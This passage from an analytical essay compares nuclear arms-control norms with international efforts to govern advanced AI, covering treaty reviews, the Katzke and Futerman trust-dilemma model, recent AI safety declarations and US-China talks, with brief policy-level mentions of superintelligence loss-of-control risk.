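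The two countries may briefly have had an informal substitute. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. In August, after the six months had passed, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, cited a source who said that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. In September, the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have started "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026).

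On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms-control talks. China has always refused to negotiate three-way cuts, because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two.

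Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on the sentence about nuclear war in 1985, as Croucher noted in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026). China, Russia, the United States, Britain and France repeated it in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. The 2022 statement also named a world without nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal, and the Arms Control Association considers the Shenzhen text weaker because it lacks any such commitment. A constructivist can fairly say that leaders who repeat a norm for four decades, even when they agree on little else, must think the world expects it of them. But the norm is against fighting a nuclear war, and the American, Chinese and Russian governments all believe they uphold it by keeping nuclear weapons to deter one.

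The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also in difficulty. Its members meet every few years to review it, and the 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, as the previous two had. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and also objected that the document no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites that were under international inspection.

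Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) concludes that these conferences should not focus on regional quarrels, since one such quarrel also caused each of the previous two to fail. The governments in New York still expressed support for the treaty itself. Their dispute was mostly about how the norm applied to one country, and a norm can survive many disputes of that kind. The attacks on Iran are more worrying, because a government deciding whether to admit inspectors will now consider that inspected sites can still be bombed.

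The number of nuclear warheads has fallen by more than four-fifths from its peak of about 70,000 in the 1980s. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that the nine nuclear states had 12,187 in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were available for use, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. States had placed 4,012 on missiles and at bomber bases, and kept at least 2,100 of those on high alert. SIPRI expects the total to start rising again, because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads more slowly while states deploy new ones faster.

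Restraint has held best in nuclear testing. Only North Korea is known to have exploded a nuclear device since 1998. The treaty that bans such explosions turned 30 in September, and a 179th country ratified it shortly before, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). It still has no legal force because 44 named countries must ratify it, and several, including the United States and China, have not. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

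This restraint is now under strain. In the autumn of 2025 Trump ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein, in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (2025), could not tell whether he meant nuclear explosions or the missile and component tests that the United States already carries out. Russia threatened to resume testing too. Trump also accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny, as Lederer reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). A state can try to hide an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock. To learn how to detect this, American scientists recently imitated it with conventional explosives in a tunnel. Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) describes the experiment as a response to suspicions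 about China.

Many countries without the bomb have tried to extend the taboo on using nuclear weapons to owning them. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 2021, forbids both. It has 75 members, and 26 more countries have signed but not ratified it, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). The members held their first review conference this autumn and on 4 December adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus, including one to set up a system to help victims of nuclear testing and use, as Arete News reported in *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

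The nuclear ban treaty has 75 members, more than the roughly one-third of all states that Finnemore and Sikkink consider the tipping point for a new norm. But it lacks the states critical to its success, including all nine nuclear powers and every member of NATO. Unlike the campaign against land mines, the campaign against nuclear weapons has so far persuaded mainly countries that had no plans to build them.

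### Do nuclear states act as one polity?

The three-part test from the beginning is whether states stay calm about each other's laboratories, help stop a weapon that threatens only someone else, and obey a common authority when it rules against them.

The great powers do not trust one another about nuclear weapons. The United States suspects China of secret nuclear tests, and the US president has responded by ordering American tests. France and Germany do trust each other, as do Argentina and Brazil, though the two South American states do so partly because they can inspect each other's nuclear facilities.

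States have sometimes cooperated against nuclear weapons that mainly threatened their rivals. Between 2006 and 2017, Russia and China repeatedly voted for UN sanctions on North Korea, whose weapons mainly threatened the United States and its allies. Both also had their own reasons to keep nuclear weapons from spreading in Asia. The cooperation ended as their relations with the United States worsened. By 2024, Russia was buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, and it vetoed renewing the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

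No authority has given the great powers an order about their nuclear weapons that they felt bound to obey. Each of the five permanent members can veto any Security Council decision against itself. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the Shenzhen declaration. In 1996 the judges of the International Court of Justice unanimously found, in an advisory opinion, that states must negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and conclude the negotiations, but thirty years later the three largest nuclear powers have not begun them.

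## What shared norms have and have not done about AI

Norms have best restrained the nuclear powers from acts that everyone would notice, such as nuclear strikes and test explosions. They have done much less to stop states from building and keeping weapons. A superintelligence may be dangerous as soon as somebody builds it, so a norm against it would have to prevent its construction, which is the harder task. But a superintelligence might also endanger its builder, and governments that believed this might hold back even if they didn't care about one another.

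### A race that neither side should want

Katzke and Futerman (2024) develop this idea in *The Manhattan Trap*, starting from the case for an American race. People who want the United States to race assume that the first state with a superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, large enough to overcome even another country's nuclear deterrent. They also assume that governments know this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman grant both assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what would follow.

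A country that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent to a rival's AI might start a war by attacking the rival's data centres and chip factories before the AI was finished. Secrecy would not help the rival much, because a country that could not keep up by stealing the work would have more reason to attack.

The state might also lose control of the AI it built. To give one country a decisive lead, the AI would have to improve too fast for anyone else to catch up, which would leave engineers very little time to learn how to control it. Even if they succeeded, the few people in charge of the AI would have enormous power over their own country, and a coup would become much easier.

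Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state should prefer a world where nobody builds a superintelligence to one where it wins the race. This makes the race a trust dilemma, in which a state does best to hold back if it expects the other to do so. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, it would do best to build regardless of what it expected the other to do. They illustrate the difference with a game in which each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it alone builds, 1 if both race, and 0 if only the other builds.

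A state that holds back alone loses 1 (*L*), and one that holds back with a faithful partner gains 8 (*G*). By the earlier rule, State A needs to be only one-ninth, or about 11 per cent, sure that B will also hold back. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspection could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

The low threshold depends heavily on the payoffs chosen. In this game, being left behind is only 1 point worse than a race, which makes sense if a race would probably ruin both countries anyway. A government that expects to survive a race, but not to survive losing one, would see a much larger gap. If being left behind is worth −20 instead of 0, the threshold rises to about 72 per cent.

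Another example in the same paper implies a still higher threshold. Suppose Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. To prefer waiting, it would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that China would hold back. (The example leaves out the risk of war and the threat to American democracy, which would lower the figure.)

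The argument about power inside a country is also more persuasive to some governments than to others. Katzke and Futerman make it in defense of American democracy. A ruler who already faces few checks might welcome a tool that removed the rest, though he might also fear the people who ran it for him.

In Katzke and Futerman's model, each government can put its own country first, as long as it believes that building the technology would be a disaster for that country and that the other government believes the same about its own country. They say explicitly that states need not take the perspective of humanity.

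### If one government doubts the danger

A government that thinks superintelligence is impossible, or not very useful in war, has no reason to race for it. The problem is a government that thinks superintelligence is possible and would be very useful in war, but doubts that it is dangerous. Suppose A is confident that its engineers can control the system, so that being the only builder is worth 12 to A instead of 2. A now does better by building, whether B holds back (12 instead of 10) or builds (1 instead of 0).

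Even if B fully understands the danger, it may have to build if A does, because racing is worth 1 to B and holding back alone is worth 0. One side that doubts the danger is therefore enough to start a race, and even the suspicion of doubt may be enough. If holding back alone is instead worth −20 to B, B should build once it sees more than about a 28 per cent chance that A will.

According to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi Jinping has said that people must keep it under control. Neither man's words settle what his government believes. Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, speaks of shared risks. Xi may be sincere, but because China is behind in the AI race, he also has a selfish reason to urge caution on the United States.

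To get out of this situation, governments would need to accept the same evidence about the danger, and each would need some sign that the others accept it. Most AI diplomacy since 2023 has tried to provide either the evidence or the sign.

### Declarations since 2023

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park and warned that the most capable AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) quotes this warning as typical of how governments weigh the risks of AI against its opportunities. The United States and China signed the declaration, but Russia did not take part.

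Many other statements have followed, of which these are the most important for a dangerous technology:

| Step | Who joined | What they agreed to do | The United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Study the risks and keep meeting | Both signed |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first | Set their own limits on acceptable risk | Companies from both signed |
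| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries | Follow broad principles for open and inclusive AI | Only China signed |
| UN panel and dialogue, August 2025 | The General Assembly, without a vote | Gather evidence and talk | Both let it pass |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries | Cooperate voluntarily, mostly on access to AI | Both signed |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission at first | Explore an international institution | Neither signed |
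| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 countries and 10 companies at first | Test models and share warnings | Neither signed, but American companies did |

None of these steps legally binds a state to stop or limit anything. Natorski finds that this is typical, and that governments have kept control of decisions even where companies and campaigners take part. Some binding rules do exist. The European Union's AI Act binds companies that sell AI in Europe, and since 2024 countries have been able to sign a Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights. But both leave out national defence, where states have most reason to fear one another.

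The American signature of 2023 soon stopped being a guide to American policy. In February 2025, three weeks after Trump returned to office, the United States refused to sign the Paris summit statement, and so did Britain. The American position changed because a new government had a different view of what mattered, not because the science had become more reassuring. The United States changed its position on Ukraine at the United Nations that month for the same reason.

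The UN's scientific panel is the step that best fits the trust dilemma. Its 40 experts report on AI's abilities and risks, much as a similar panel does for climate change. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that the panel gives all countries the same evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The Global Dialogue on AI Governance then gives every country a chance to discuss that evidence. However, the panel is not allowed to study military AI. The United States is also unlikely to accept its findings easily, since it was one of only two countries to vote against the panel's members when the General Assembly approved them in February 2026.

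The most ambitious request for an institution came in September 2026, when the leaders of 20 countries issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to let independent experts test their most advanced models before release. They also asked UN members to explore a new body that could set standards, make verification possible and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". One more country had joined by the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The first 20 included South Africa and Kazakhstan, which both gave up nuclear weapons, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states. The body they describe could call a meeting about a dangerous model, but it would not be able to order anyone to switch the model off.

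### The Paris Call and the UN's deadline

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain were the first countries to sign. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone but no longer lists the Japanese company Sakana AI.

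The companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to disclose what their models can do and what risks they know of. They also promised to build in ways of shutting a model down, even while they are still training it or using it only internally. This matters because a model might be dangerous before anyone sells it. But they agreed to outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and they left safety standards to national authorities.

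Versions of the text differ over verification. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list it among the things that urgently need results, but the same passage in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits the word.

The declaration has no deadlines and no common limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it is too weak. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that Bessent joined the discussion but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta had signed the Seoul commitments two years earlier. Those went further in one respect, because each company promised not to develop a model at all if it could not keep the risk below a limit it would set for itself.

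Two weeks later, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked for something closer to a worldwide agreement. He urged governments to spend no more than a year developing a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. They could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a way of testing models and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

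Many of the governments he was addressing also worried that they would never get AI. The summit's declaration called for investment in AI in poorer countries. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, wanted every country to be able to build and use AI on its own terms. Governments with this worry are unlikely to think first about stopping the technology.

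### Talks between Washington and Beijing

A framework without the United States and China would leave out the two countries most likely to race each other on AI. Their officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi went further when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. They agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while the Chinese announcement kept the ordinary term. The American name does not mean that they had agreed to discuss superintelligence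 as Katzke and Futerman define it.

Before the next summit, Bessent said the United States and China would compare methods for testing advanced models before release and try to prevent misunderstandings, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to the same report.

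The warning channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The two sides could install the hotline without much trust in each other. Using the AI channel may take more trust, since a government would sometimes have to admit that it was losing control of its system, and its rival could exploit that. Public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

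When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told the Pacific leaders gathered there that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two had nevertheless agreed on minimum guardrails between themselves. If so, Trump had shifted his position since September.

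Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This covers far more decisions than the nuclear agreement of 2024, but it may require less in each case. For example, an officer who has ten seconds to approve a computer's choice of target is involved in the decision but does not really control it.

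The United States had also tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that disputes over chips and export controls remained open afterward. An American official could say that the limits make a race less likely by keeping China well behind, while a Chinese official could see them as proof that the United States is already racing. Both readings are reasonable. The two officials would be interpreting the same gesture, much as ego and alter do in Wendt's first encounter.

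### Weapons that choose their own targets

Governments have argued for much longer about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision each time. After 13 years of discussion at a UN arms conference in Geneva, they agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draw up a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

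In December 2024, 166 states voted in the UN General Assembly for further talks on autonomous weapons, about two and a half times the one-third of all states that Finnemore and Sikkink consider a tipping point for a norm. Only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. This support has not been enough to establish the norm. The Geneva conference works by consensus, so a single military power can block all the other states.

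Supporters of a ban could leave the conference and write their own treaty, as the campaign against land mines did in the 1990s. Their treaty would probably be stronger, but the countries building the weapons would probably not join. Guterres still wants a binding treaty and has asked governments to start negotiating one urgently.

### Why AI is harder to control than the bomb

Governments have built and owned nuclear weapons from the start, whereas the most advanced AI is built by private companies that answer to investors and customers as well as to governments. Company signatures therefore matter in the Paris Call, and the absence of Google and Meta weakens it. Private ownership also makes the Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946 much harder to imitate. That plan would have had an international authority take over every dangerous nuclear plant, and an equivalent for AI would have to take over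 some of the most valuable businesses in the world.

A state saves money by giving up a nuclear warhead, which produces no income. But AI helps people write software and search for new drugs, so a government that gave it up would make its citizens poorer. Katzke and Futerman accept that states will not agree to control AI in general, and want to forbid only a project to build superintelligence, which nobody depends on yet.

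The distinction draws on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that states find it easier to control a technology when inspectors can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and when it is not widely used across the economy. Otherwise inspectors either miss the weapon or see too many other secrets. A superintelligence project might meet both conditions at first. But companies are trying to make each commercial model more capable than the last, and a company could approach superintelligence this way without starting a separate project that inspectors could find.

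Software is also easy to copy. SIPRI can estimate how many warheads exist because each is an object that somebody has to store and guard. A trained model is a file, so a thief could carry it out of the building, and a state that promised to delete it could keep another copy. Some companies publish their models for anyone to download. The signatories of the Paris Call acknowledged that users can remove the safeguards from these models, but they wanted to preserve the benefits of publishing them.

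Inspectors would therefore have to look mainly at the training of new models. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because they think superintelligence would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see without revealing anything that rivals do not already know. They would add whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring built into the chips. In a footnote, they concede that control would become harder if engineers learned to spread training over many sites or to do it with much less computing power. Analysts also cannot tell what a data centre is running just by seeing it. This matters because, by the earlier arithmetic, inspectors who miss half of all cheating hardly lower the trust a state needs.

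The nuclear taboo also developed after Hiroshima, whereas people use AI every day without harm. It would be hard to make them feel the same way about training a model as many of them do about dropping a nuclear bomb.

### How much time there may be

Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Shane Legg, another founder, gives a more modest version a 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Both men work for a company that gains from excitement about AI. Neither forecast is about superintelligence, which might come much later, though governments cannot count on that.

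States have sometimes adopted a norm quickly. The main campaign against land mines began in 1992, and governments signed the treaty five years later. Changes in identity and trust have taken longer. Argentina and Brazil took 12 years to go from their agreement on river dams to a joint inspection agency. At the European Commission, even officials who joined before the age of thirty would have taken about 13 years to move from neutrality to mild support for European authority.

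If general AI is 15 years away, instead of the three Hassabis estimates, two rivals would have enough time to do what Argentina and Brazil did, provided they started soon and neither changed its mind. Fifteen years would still be far too short for a worldwide identity to form. Wendt guesses that a world state will take 100 to 200 years.

### The constructivist reply

Constructivists can fairly say that all norms look weak at the beginning. A norm starts with campaigners, declarations and a few willing governments, and women's suffrage would have looked like a failure in 1900. The language on AI has become more specific in only three years. The governments at Bletchley warned of catastrophic harm in general terms, while the signatories of the Paris Call named loss of control as a risk and shutdown as part of the remedy. Britain refused to sign in Paris in 2025 but signed there in 2026. According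 to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026), it wants to take international AI norms next year to the G20, which includes the United States, China and Russia.

Scientists may also spread norms between governments that distrust each other. Emanuel Adler argued this about nuclear weapons in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992). In his account, a small group of American scientists and strategists worked out the theory of arms control around 1960. They persuaded their government that the United States would be safer if neither side could defend itself against the other's missiles, and passed the idea on to Soviet colleagues. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited such defences.

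Something similar has begun with AI. In March 2024, leading computer scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on red lines for AI, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Government institutes that test AI models now compare their methods through an international network. Constructivists can add that AI will advance before any world government exists, so people who want to control it have to work with existing norms and networks.

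Their point about urgency is correct. Adler's history shows that experts can change what governments think is in their interest, but also that this influence has limits. The missile treaty followed the theory by about 12 years. It relied on satellites to check compliance and did not require either country to give up its nuclear weapons. The United States withdrew from it in 2002, after a new president decided that missile defence was worth having.

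Companies may be less reliable than scientists at spreading shared norms, since they compete and sell the product they would have to restrain. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that leading figures linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged the industry to slow down, but that the chiefs of Nvidia and Meta oppose this. In September several executives signed an agreement with Trump that relied mainly on self-regulation. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not, and states face a similar problem on a larger scale.

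### Do states act as one polity over AI?

The first part of the three-part test is whether states stay calm about one another's laboratories. The United States limits the chips that China can buy because it fears what Chinese laboratories might do with them. Katzke and Futerman think a state in a real race might prepare to attack its rival's data centres. Neither country has done so, but perhaps only because neither yet believes the other is close to a decisive advantage.

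States would also have to help stop a forbidden programme even when it threatened only other states. None has had the chance to do so, because states have not agreed on which programmes to forbid. The closest thing to such help is the warning channel between Washington and Beijing, which would at least let one government tell the other about a danger that had not yet crossed the border.

There is also no common authority whose rulings a state could obey. Guterres has asked for independent oversight, and the countries behind the Call for Control want an institution that could convene states. Neither proposal would give anyone the power to close a laboratory in California or Shenzhen, and the American president does not support even these modest plans.
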